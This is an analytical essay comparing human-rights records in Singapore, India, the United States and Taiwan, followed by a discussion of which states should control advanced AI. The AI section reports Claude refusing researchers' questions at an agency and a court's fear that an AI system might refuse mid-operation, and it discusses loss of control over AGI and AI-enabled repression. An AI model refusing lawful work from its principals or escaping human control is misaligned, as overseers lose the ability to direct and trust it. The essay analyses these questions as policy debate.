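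Homicide and imprisonment rates do not depend on an analyst's judgement. These are approximate recent figures per 100,000 people, along with the number of executions in 2025.

| | Singapore | India | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicides a year | 0.1–0.2 | 2–3 | 5 | 1 or fewer |
| Prisoners | under 200 | about 40 | over 500 | over 200 |
| Executions in 2025 (number) | 17 | 0 | 47 | 1 |

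An American is dozens of times more likely to be murdered than a Singaporean. Private criminals commit most murders, but protecting people from them is part of a state's rights record, so the difference counts in Singapore's favour. It is less clear that Singapore's political restrictions help keep its murder rate low. Singapore has almost no privately owned guns and a large, honest police force, and a democracy can have both. Taiwan is nearly as safe and scores 27 out of 28 on expression, belief and association.

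India's low imprisonment rate is weak evidence of liberty, because about three-quarters of its prisoners are awaiting trial, and many are held for longer than the maximum sentence they could receive. Most prisoners in the United States have been sentenced. Their number rose from about 200,000 in 1970 to about 1.2 million in 2025, and hundreds of thousands more people are in local jails. At the end of 2025 the government was also holding more than 68,000 people in immigration detention, where 32 people had died during the year, the most since 2004.

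American police kill more than 1,000 people a year, or three to four per million people, according to counts by journalists and researchers. Many of the dead were armed, and some of the shootings were plainly justified. Indian authorities recorded roughly 80 to 170 deaths a year in police "encounters" between 2016 and 2022, a much lower rate, though Indian police have often staged such encounters and the official count may be too low. Singapore's police kill no one in most years, whereas at the American rate they would kill about 20 people a year.

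### Executions and caning

Singapore hanged nobody in 2020 or 2021, 11 people in 2022, and 17 in 2025, its highest total since 2003. Most of the 17 had trafficked drugs. Singapore has about 6 million people, so its 2025 rate was 2.8 executions per million, about 20 times the American rate. India last executed anyone in 2020. Taiwan executed one person in January 2025, its first execution in almost five years.

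In 2025, executions and police killings together came to about three deaths per million people in Singapore and between three and four per million in the United States. Singapore's advantage is small if every killing by the state counts equally. It disappears if a planned execution is worse than a shooting in a confrontation, and becomes very large if executions after a fair trial do not count at all.

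Fair trials matter a great deal in drug cases because the Misuse of Drugs Act prescribes death for trafficking more than 15 grams of heroin or 500 grams of cannabis. Anyone caught with more than 2 grams of heroin must prove that it was not for trafficking, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Since 2013 judges have been able to sentence couriers to life imprisonment and caning instead of death, but usually only if the prosecutor certifies that they gave substantial help in disrupting the trade. This rule favours couriers with useful information, which the lowest-ranking ones often lack. Nagaenthran Dharmalingam, a Malaysian whose IQ a psychologist had measured at 69, carried about 43 grams of heroin into Singapore in 2009. The courts found that he had understood what he was doing, and Singapore hanged him in April 2022.

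The government answers that the death penalty saves lives by deterring traffickers. Its main evidence is that the average amount of opium traffickers carried fell by 66 per cent in the four years after 1990, when it made death mandatory for trafficking more than 1.2 kilograms. This suggests that traffickers knew the law and adjusted their loads, but it does not show that less opium reached Singapore, because they could have made more trips. Ministers also point to surveys in which about three-quarters of residents support the death penalty for the gravest crimes.

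Research on murder offers little support for the claim that executions deter crime. *Executions, Deterrence, and Homicide* (Zimring, Fagan and Johnson 2010) compared Singapore with Hong Kong, which has not executed anyone since 1966. Singapore's executions rose sharply in the mid-1990s and then fell steeply, but homicide rates in the two cities were similar throughout and declined together. Drug traffickers may weigh risks more carefully than murderers, so the comparison does not settle whether hanging deters them. Even so, a government that kills people to deter crime should bear the burden of proving that doing so works.

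Singapore is also the only one of the four countries whose courts sentence people to caning. A prison officer strikes the offender's bare buttocks with a rattan cane, up to 24 times, with a doctor present. The law exempts all women, and men over 50. Caning is compulsory for offences such as robbery, and in November 2025 parliament added scams, with a minimum of six strokes. The Court of Appeal held in 2015 that caning was neither torture nor unconstitutional. United Nations human rights bodies regard judicial corporal punishment as a breach of the ban on torture and cruel treatment, and by that standard Singapore violates a core physical integrity right every week. Singapore has not joined the convention against torture.

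### Speech, protest and opposition

Under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019, any minister who considers an online statement false, and thinks it in the public interest to act, can order the author to publish a correction beside it. The minister can also have the statement removed. The author must comply at once and can appeal only afterwards, first to the minister and then to the High Court. Deliberately spreading a falsehood that harms the public interest carries up to five years in prison.

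Ministers defend the law by pointing out that it covers facts and not opinions, that a correction leaves the original post up for readers to compare, and that a judge can overrule them. In 2021 the Court of Appeal set aside part of an order against the opposition Singapore Democratic Party. These are real limits, and a correction is milder than a libel suit. The weakness is that the government decides first, even in disputes about its own conduct. Many of the early orders went to opposition politicians and critical websites, and opposition parties have no equivalent power to make ministers correct their statements.

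The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 lets the home affairs minister order platforms to block content or hand over information about accounts he suspects of acting for a foreign power. Officials can also designate "politically significant persons", who must report foreign donations and connections. The first person they designated under the law, in February 2024, was Philip Chan, a naturalised businessman with ties to China. The government argues that a small, multiethnic state is easy for foreign powers to manipulate, and that evidence from intelligence agencies cannot be disclosed in open court. Other governments share the worry about foreign manipulation. Appeals against the minister's directions go to a tribunal led by a judge, and the ordinary courts may review only whether the government followed the procedure, the same limit that parliament imposed on judicial review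 of security detentions in 1989.

Libel suits have continued. In 2021 courts ordered the blogger Leong Sze Hian to pay Lee Hsien Loong 133,000 Singapore dollars for sharing an article on Facebook. They also ordered Terry Xu, editor of the website The Online Citizen, to pay Lee 210,000 Singapore dollars over another article. Later that year the authorities suspended the website's licence because it would not fully disclose its funding.

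Pritam Singh's conviction for lying to a parliamentary committee is the latest big case against an opposition politician. It arose from a false story that one of his party's members of parliament told in 2021 about how police had treated a sexual assault victim. The court fined him the maximum of 7,000 Singapore dollars on each of two charges. PAP leaders say the law applies to everyone, and cite S. Iswaran, a serving transport minister who was charged over gifts from businessmen and received a 12-month sentence in October 2024. His case is good evidence that the PAP does not protect its own members, but weaker evidence of equal treatment, because nobody outside the government could have forced it to prosecute him.

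Governments in democracies also use the law against their opponents. Between 2014 and 2024, India's financial crimes agency investigated 121 political leaders, 115 of them from opposition parties. Freedom House reports that of 25 opposition leaders who faced corruption allegations and then joined the ruling party, 23 had their cases dropped or resolved in their favour. In the United States, President Trump publicly pressed the Justice Department to act against people he saw as enemies, and in 2025 it indicted a former head of the FBI, the attorney general of New York and Trump's own former national security adviser.

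Indian and American governments, unlike Singapore's, do this to opponents who can replace them, and parties in both countries regularly lose power. Americans who object to the president's conduct can also march, as about five million people did in June 2025, most without trouble. In Singapore a political procession needs a police permit, which the police seldom give. In February 2024 about 70 people walked to the presidential palace to deliver letters about the war in Gaza. Prosecutors charged three women with organising the walk. A court acquitted them in October 2025, and the prosecution appealed.

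### Private life and foreign workers

In some areas of private life, Singapore protects people better than at least one of the democracies. Its law allows abortion on request up to 24 weeks, while 13 American states had near-total bans by 2025. Followers of minority religions are also much safer in Singapore than in India, where one research group counted 97 per cent more anti-Muslim hate speech events in 2025 than in 2023. But Singapore has banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisation since 1972, and it jails young men of that faith who refuse military service.

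Singapore was the last of the four to act on gay rights. Same-sex couples have been able to marry throughout the United States since 2015 and in Taiwan since 2019. India's Supreme Court struck down that country's ban on gay sex in 2018. In February 2022 Singapore's Court of Appeal declined to strike down a similar ban, holding only that the state could not enforce it because the government had promised not to. Ministers then told parliament that a future court might strike the law down, and gave this as a reason to repeal it. The repeal therefore resulted partly from the court's ruling and partly from the government's wish to keep courts out of the matter.

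Singapore's record on socio-economic rights is worst for foreign workers. About 1.9 million of its 6.1 million people are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and more than a million of them hold work permits for jobs such as construction, shipbuilding and housework. A work permit ties its holder to one employer, who can cancel it. Many workers arrive owing agents months of wages, which makes it risky to complain. Permit holders need official permission to marry a citizen or permanent resident, and the government usually sends home a domestic worker who becomes pregnant.

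During the pandemic, the state restricted migrant workers more tightly than other residents. In April 2020 the government confined more than 300,000 of them to crowded dormitories, and by December nearly half had caught the virus. Other residents could move about fairly freely from that summer, but dormitory residents needed permission to go out until 2022, though the rules gradually loosened. The government can point out that it paid for their treatment, that very few died, and that it has since limited new dormitories to 12 people per room. It also says that workers come by choice because they earn more than at home. That is true, and it explains why so many put up with these rules, but an employer's power over a worker in debt is still the sort of threat that Shue thought a right should guard against.

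Freedom House nevertheless gives Singapore, the United States and Taiwan the same 3 points for freedom from exploitation. It mentions inadequate protection of migrant workers in Taiwan too. India, where tens of millions of people are estimated to be in bonded labour, gets 2.

### Why the indices disagree about the courts

Freedom House gives Singapore 1 point out of 4 for an independent judiciary, fewer than India's 2. But the World Justice Project, an American organisation that surveys lawyers and households, ranks Singapore far above India for the rule of law. Its *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025) places Singapore 16th of 143 countries, the United States 27th and India 86th, and does not cover Taiwan. In October 2026 Singapore rose to 14th, according to The Straits Times's *S'pore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (2026), while the United States fell to 30th and India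 to 88th, according to The Indian Express's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026).

Singapore's overall score in the index gains from its results for civil justice, criminal justice, and order and security. The World Justice Project (2022) ranked it 8th of 140 countries for civil justice and 7th for criminal justice. The United States ranked 37th of 143 for both in the World Justice Project's *The United States Ranks 27 out of 143* (2025). For order and security, Singapore ranked 3rd in 2022 and 1st in 2026, while the United States ranked 35th in 2025.

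Much of the disagreement about courts arises because the organisations measure different things. Freedom House asks whether the judiciary is independent. The World Justice Project's civil justice score is a simple average of seven measures: access, discrimination, corruption, government influence on judges, delay, enforcement and alternatives to going to court. A country that scored 0.4 on government influence and 0.9 on the other six would still average 0.83. Criminal justice also has seven measures, one of which is government influence.

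The two organisations also rely on different people. The World Justice Project sends questionnaires to local lawyers and academics who deal with commercial, criminal, labour and health law. Most of their cases have nothing to do with politics, and in those Singapore's courts are quick, competent and clean. Freedom House's analysts focus more on the few cases in which the government has a strong interest. A Singapore judge who refuses to examine the reasons for a security detention is also obeying the law as parliament rewrote it, so a lawyer can truthfully answer that nobody put improper pressure on that judge.

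The two scores are therefore compatible. The World Justice Project's is more useful to a company suing a supplier, and Freedom House's to a dissident.

Differences in weighting explain much less of the disagreement about rights in general. Singapore ranked 39th of 140 countries on the World Justice Project's measure of fundamental rights in 2022, and the United States ranked 42nd of 143 in 2025. Because the years differ, the ranks do not show which country is ahead now, but the ranks are surprisingly close given that Freedom House puts the two countries 20 points apart on civil liberties. Both measures leave out voting. Expression, religion, association and labour rights make up four of the eight parts of the World Justice Project's measure, about the same share as in Freedom House's questions. The two measures more likely differ because residents and outside analysts judge the same country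 differently.

Governments can publicise the result that suits them. Singapore's anti-corruption agency, the CPIB, says in a publication titled *Rule of Law Index* that the country "ranks 2nd out of 143 countries in the 2025 Rule of Law Index", but that was its rank for absence of corruption rather than its overall rank.

### Errors in measuring rights

Freedom House hires outside analysts to score countries using news, reports by non-governmental organisations and conversations with local contacts. Advisers and staff then review the scores until they reach a consensus, according to Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). Consensus removes some individual mistakes, but not those the whole group shares. An analyst who already thinks of Singapore as authoritarian may mark it down on a question they know little about. The political scientists Andrew Little and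 Anne Meng have argued that part of the recent worldwide decline in democracy scores may reflect more pessimistic experts, because objective signs such as how often governments lose elections had changed little. Defenders of expert scores reply that such signs miss the subtler methods modern governments use.

K. Shanmugam, Singapore's long-serving home affairs minister, made a similar complaint in 2010 about a press freedom ranking that placed Singapore below Guinea, where soldiers had massacred protesters the year before. He had a point, because a scale that measures legal controls on newspapers is a poor guide to reporters' physical safety, and readers easily confuse the two.

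Other errors make Singapore's record look better than it is. Analysts can count only abuses that somebody reports. In the United States, a coalition of organisations recorded 188 assaults on journalists in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. Singapore has few independent newsrooms or human rights groups to keep such a count, and those that exist face pressure. The Transformative Justice Collective, which campaigns against the death penalty and publicises individual cases, received several correction orders in 2024. That December the government declared its website and social media pages to be sources of falsehoods, which bars it from earning money through them. The government says the group repeatedly published untrue statements about executions and prisoners. Even if it did, others who might look into a prisoner's case now know they could be penalised for a mistake.

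The US State Department's yearly reports, on which the Political Terror Scale relies, do not cover the United States. The reports published in August 2025 were also much shorter and dropped whole categories of abuse, so later scores may look better only because coders have less information. This adds to the problem of changing standards that Fariss found.

Fear causes the largest error in counts of political cases, because frightened people give the police no reason to arrest them. The number of people a state punishes for speaking is the number who speak multiplied by the chance of punishment. Suppose the police in one country arrest 1 per cent of 10,000 protesters, while in another only 20 people dare to protest and the police arrest 90 per cent of them. The first country records 100 arrests and the second 18, although a protester in the second is 90 times as likely to be arrested. We therefore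 cannot tell from Singapore's short list of political cases alone whether the government tolerates critics or few people dare to criticise it.

Surveys do not fully solve this. A Singaporean may hesitate to tell an interviewer that the government punishes criticism. Someone who has never wanted to hold a march may sincerely answer that people are free to do so. Singaporeans can also compare their country with its neighbours, while Americans tend to compare theirs with its own past or ideals. Either habit would raise Singapore's score relative to the American one.

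These errors affect some rights much more than others. The scores for expression could be badly wrong in either direction, because an editor who drops a story leaves no record of it. Deaths are harder to hide. To kill at the American rate, Singapore's police would have to shoot dead about 20 people a year and conceal nearly all of the deaths from families, hospitals and neighbours in a crowded city where almost everyone carries a phone.

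## The case for democratic control of advanced AI, 2024–2026

The best-known argument for putting democracies in control of advanced AI depends only partly on how well they protect rights. It comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes what could go well with AI, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, describes what could go wrong. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works unsupervised for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. In January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away.

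### Reasons about rights and reasons about power

In 2024 Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies he called an "entente". Its members would secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. They would use their lead to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to any country that supported their strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing with democracies than to fight a stronger opponent.

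Amodei argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, both to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states and to prevent human rights abuses within those states. The first reason would apply to any hostile state with better AI, however well it treated its own people, while the second would apply even to a weak autocracy that threatened nobody abroad.

The commentator Richard D. North (2025), who published extracts from the essay with his replies, called this passage the core of Amodei's naivety. He saw no obvious way for foreign AI to undermine governments that already control what their citizens read. He also noted that two or three of the East Asian economies whose growth Amodei cited as a precedent for poor countries had grown under authoritarian rule.

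In his 2026 essay, Amodei develops the arguments about both power and rights. He compares a war between a state with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice, and fears that the leading state could use each generation of AI to build the next, so that nobody could catch up. He also fears that AI would make repression more thorough and much harder to overthrow. He adds that denying autocracies chips for a few years would help with safety, because democracies could use the time to build AI more carefully and still stay ahead.

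The rights reason does not depend on the power reason, as Amodei's reply to one objection shows. If several rival states had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, the worry about conquest would largely disappear. Amodei still considers this a terrible outcome, because each government could repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with.

He then ranks the actors he worries about, in order of severity:

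1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI for surveillance, including against Uyghurs.
2. **Democracies that are competitive in AI.** They need AI to defend themselves, but could turn it against their own people.
3. **Non-democratic countries with large data centres.** Most have no company that builds leading models, but a government could seize the data centres and use the AI running there.
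4. **AI companies.** They have the models and the expertise, and some have daily contact with millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei chose these actors for their access to AI, their political power or their history of repression. Only the last criterion is about rights, so the United States can rank as a greater worry than an autocracy that has a much worse rights record but only hosts other people's computers.

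Amodei also raises a stronger view, that autocracy is completely unacceptable once AI is powerful. He compares autocracy to feudalism, which the industrial revolution made unworkable. The comparison combines a prediction with a moral judgement. Feudalism declined partly because other arrangements produced more, whereas Amodei fears that AI will make autocracies stronger and more durable. If he is right, autocracy would become less acceptable because it had become more effective. The moral judgement is based on what an autocrat with powerful AI could do, so it applies even to a kind ruler with a good record.

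### Repression without willing helpers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their repression. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers to watch a population of some 16 million. Amodei argues that this need limits what autocrats can do, because people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Set out in steps, the argument is:

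1. To repress a population, a ruler needs many people to watch it and to use force against it.
2. When orders become cruel enough, some of these people refuse, warn the victims or change sides.
3. Rulers therefore avoid some orders, and sometimes fall after giving one.
4. AI could do the watching, and autonomous weapons could supply the force.
5. So a ruler with powerful AI could give orders that too few people would have carried out.

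Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines in February 1986 after part of his army rebelled and other soldiers refused to attack the crowds protecting the rebels. But such refusals often fail. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him, and other officers led his army into the city.

An official who refuses orders can also help people without bringing down the government. Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in Xinjiang, quietly released more than 7,000 people from detention camps, according to party documents that The New York Times obtained in 2019. The party prosecuted him. If software had decided who stayed in the camps, those people would have been released only if it made a mistake.

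Suppose an order fails if anyone refuses it, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. An order that needs 300 people then succeeds about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), while one that needs five succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and in reality one refusal rarely stops an operation and people are more likely to refuse when others do. But an order that needs fewer people still gives fewer of them a chance to obstruct it.

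Amodei lists four tools that could replace or weaken human helpers. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all electronic communications and pick out people who disagree with the government, even if they have never said so openly. Personalised propaganda could make people accept treatment they would otherwise rebel against. AI could also advise a ruler on how to combine the other three.

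Step 5 is in some tension with the rest of his essay, where he describes AI models as unpredictable and hard to control. A dictator could not fully rely on an army of such systems. But much repression needs only moderate reliability. A government that wants to frighten its critics can tolerate a surveillance system that wrongly flags some loyal citizens, though a democracy with working courts would find such errors harder to tolerate.

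### Weaker restraints in democracies

This argument also applies to democracies. Democratic governments need police, soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and citizens are protected partly because these people are unwilling to abuse them. Amodei accepts this, and compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. The United States has laws against turning its security forces on its own people, but he thinks tools that need very few operators could be used to get around these laws.

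One of Amodei's examples shows how a shortage of labour can protect people where the law does not. He thinks the American government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution. In the past, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, so they would have been of little use. AI could transcribe them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. Amodei wants new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to deal with such cases. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He would allow autonomous weapons, with great caution, because they have legitimate uses in defence. His main fear about them is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

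The magazine Current Affairs called Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other, and objected that he was handing powerful AI to the American military. The first charge is unfair to the 2026 essay, which ranks democracies as the second-greatest worry. It is fairer as a criticism of the coalition plan, under which states would hold military superiority because they are democracies now. The plan offers little remedy if one of them stops being democratic.

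Automation might make that more likely. Moritz von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why democracy spread and asked whether the causes would survive AI. He concentrated on countries where the rulers themselves extended the vote, and found three main reasons why they did so:

- **Equality.** As the gap between rich and poor narrowed, and as the rich became able to move their capital abroad, they had less to fear from poor voters who might tax them.
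- **War.** Governments needed large armies and higher taxes, and gave people the vote in return.
- **Work.** Industry needed educated workers, who could bargain for more.

AI could weaken all three. If a few firms own the machines that do most of the work, inequality may grow. A government with autonomous weapons needs fewer soldiers, and an economy that runs on AI needs fewer educated workers. Von Knebel also thinks AI could remove an old handicap of autocracies by letting a central government process the volume of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. He also lists some effects that could favor democracy. Governments may still need taxes, skilled people remain scarce in AI development, and cheap drones could give citizens weapons that rulers have to fear.

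Von Knebel's mechanism is related to Amodei's, but it covers everyone whose work, taxes or military service gives rulers a reason to treat them well, not only those who carry out repression. A teacher who will never be ordered to repress anyone still has some bargaining power because the economy needs teachers.

Singapore does not fit this theory well. It has conscripted its young men since 1967 and depends on a highly educated workforce, yet its rulers have kept their hold on power. Its need for soldiers and skilled workers may still explain part of its good record on housing and schools. Von Knebel thinks that once rulers no longer need their people's labour, some may still provide services to keep popular support, as the Gulf states do, and that such autocracies might be the most stable. He offers this as a possibility, based on a review of past research with few comparable cases. If he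 is right, Amodei's comparison with feudalism fails as a prediction, because the autocracies that survived would include some that treated their people fairly well.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the American government fought over almost exactly the limits that Amodei had proposed. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It feared that surveillance would harm civil liberties, but its objection to the weapons was that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*.

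On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that governments had previously reserved that label for foreign adversaries. Days before the order, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology. The military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

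Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation in March and blocked it permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it and did not genuinely fear sabotage. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

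On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel order. The law behind that order defines supply chain risk more broadly and, on the majority's reading, requires no hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a planned military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a system running on Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and cost lives. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and had not meant it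 for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

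The appeals court's reasoning matters for Amodei's argument about refusal. If AI takes over work that soldiers and officials used to do, training it to refuse certain orders is one way to keep some restraint. The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon treat that refusal as a security risk and exclude the supplier. Judge Lin's ruling restricts how harshly the government may punish a company that insists on such limits, but it does not oblige anyone to buy from it. If a rival company will supply a model without those limits, Anthropic's refusal will have as little effect as General Xu's did.

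The Pentagon has a good democratic argument. Americans elect the president, who is answerable for what the armed forces do, but they did not elect Anthropic. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and many people would not want a private company to decide which lawful military operations can go ahead. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the dangers. But the law has not caught up with the technology, as Amodei's example of recorded conversations shows, so "lawful" may allow far more surveillance than voters agreed to. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used.

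The dispute is mixed evidence about restraint in democracies. The American government tried to punish a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance, but the company could sue, obtain a ruling that the government's security claims were baseless, and stay in business. Unlike Singapore's courts in security detentions, the American courts could examine whether the government had good reasons for its claims, although the appeals court deferred to the government on national security.

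### Tegmark's objection to the coalition

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who researches AI safety, argues that Amodei's coalition would fail even by its own members' standards. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, calls the plan a "suicide race". An ordinary arms race at least leaves one country ahead of its rival, but here he expects disaster for both as soon as either reaches the goal. His argument runs:

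1. If democracies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, China will race too.
2. Both sides will cut corners on safety to win.
3. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
4. So whoever wins will probably build something that nobody controls.

If he is right, it hardly matters whether the winner is a democracy. The arguments about rights and those about power both depend on a government being able to decide how its AI behaves, because even a state that respects rights cannot protect anyone with a system that doesn't follow its orders.

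Amodei disagrees mainly with step 3. He regards loss of control as a real risk but denies that theory shows it to be inevitable or even probable, and he thinks first-principles predictions of AI behaviour have a poor record. Tegmark had already challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. The lack of a proven plan is a good reason for caution, but we cannot infer from it how likely failure is.

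A reader who commented on Tegmark's essay asked whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing to build AGI makes sense only if it reduces the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by more than it increases the chance of losing control. Someone who expects China to build AGI anyway will think racing greatly reduces the chance of authoritarian rule, but the reduction will seem much smaller to someone who thinks China is racing largely because the United States is.

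Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for medicines and aircraft, and nobody could deploy AGI without quantitative evidence that it was safe. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press the rest of the world to follow. His plan would therefore make an autocracy one of the two states mainly responsible for AI safety, because he cares about whether a state stops its companies from building AI that nobody can control.

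In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. His compromise is to deny autocracies chips and spend the resulting lead on safety. One weakness of this plan is that companies inside democracies also race against one another. Amodei wants common legal rules to restrain them, but admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals.

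### What the Emirates and Singapore actually do

China is the only autocracy that comes close to leading in AI development. The others, most clearly the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, host data centers, invest in companies or help to write rules.

The Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and V-Dem classifies it as a closed autocracy. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the Emirati and American governments announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building it. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. The advanced chips need American export licences, so the US government can block expansion. Emirati institutes also develop their own models, such as Falcon,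 but these trail the leading American and Chinese ones.

The Emirates provides excellent public services to its citizens, but it does not meet the definition of a rights-respecting autocracy. In July 2024 a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced 43 people to life imprisonment after a mass trial of activists and government critics, many of whom had already spent about ten years in prison. Amodei's worry that a government might seize the data centres on its territory applies here. He acknowledges the argument that data centres controlled by companies from democracies could help those democracies compete with China, but on balance he advises caution about placing very large ones where the rule of law is weaker.

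Anthropic has still accepted money from such states. In a memo to staff that Wired reported in July 2025, Amodei conceded that investment from the Gulf would probably enrich dictators, but argued that the company needed the capital to stay at the frontier. In February 2026 the company raised 30 billion dollars in a round co-led by GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX also took part. A minority stake gives each government an interest in the company's success but does not let it decide how Claude behaves.

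Singapore has no leading AI developer. Its national programme builds SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, largely by adapting models from foreign companies such as Google and Alibaba. The country has over 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, much of it for ordinary cloud services, and little land or spare electricity for more. Singapore also matters to the chip controls that Amodei's strategy depends on, because many foreign companies buy chips through their offices there. In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

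Singapore has more influence as a host for negotiations. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. Tegmark helped to organise the meeting, which produced the Singapore Consensus, a non-binding list of research priorities for assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them after release. The aim was to find topics on which rivals gain by sharing knowledge, as airlines do when they share information about accidents. Singapore is well placed to host such talks because it is on good terms with both Washington and Beijing and has no leading AI company of its own to protect.

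In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator published a voluntary framework for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, name the people responsible for the agent, and have a person approve important or irreversible actions. It also advises them to test agents before and after release and to tell users what the agents can do.

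The framework's advice to keep a person in charge of important decisions would preserve some of the opportunities for human refusal that Amodei fears losing. But it is guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents, and it doesn't change ministers' powers. It gives no new legal protection to an official in Singapore who refuses to approve an AI system's list of people to detain, or to the people on the list.

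## Whether a rights-based argument must favour Singapore over a worse democracy

Someone can believe that democracies protect rights, accept that Singapore has a better rights record than a particular democracy, and still prefer that democracy as an AI steward without contradicting themselves. The comparison argument rules this out only with the help of premises that its short form leaves unstated. For an autocracy S and a democracy D, they are:

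1. The better steward is whichever state would better protect people's rights, and nothing else bears on the choice.
2. S has a better rights record than D when every right counts at its proper weight.
3. A state's past record is a good guide to how it would treat people once it controlled powerful AI.
4. A state's treatment of people at home is a good guide to how it would treat people abroad.
5. People should compare the two states directly, instead of following a general rule about which kind of government to trust.

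If all five are true, S is preferable to D. The further conclusion that S should actually be a steward needs a sixth premise:

6. Some state must do the job, and none better than S is available.

Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for and against several of these premises, but mostly while discussing other topics. Applying their arguments to a choice between Singapore and a worse democracy therefore involves reconstruction.

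### Accepting the conclusion

Richard Arneson has published the best defence of the first premise. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2009) begins with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, that "things belong to people who are good for them". In the play, a judge gives a child to the servant who raised him instead of to his birth mother. Arneson thinks of political power in much the same way. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he calls any regime "a tool, to be assessed entirely by the consequences". He writes that someone defending an undemocratic government for Canada would only have to show that it would do slightly better than every other system Canada could adopt, not that it would govern well.

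Arneson uses an imagined version of mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland to show how badly a democracy can treat people. In it, a permanent Protestant majority passes laws to keep Catholics in an inferior position. Catholics can vote, speak and organise, but they are always outvoted. He thinks the real Northern Ireland may have come close to this for long periods.

He also imagines an autocracy in which one party holds all political power and uses it to carry out John Rawls's theory of justice, except for the part about democracy. People have free speech, freedom of conscience and protection from arbitrary arrest. Anyone with enough talent and ambition can join the party and rise in it, and everyone else can organise and petition the government. Many people who care about rights would choose this state over that Northern Ireland.

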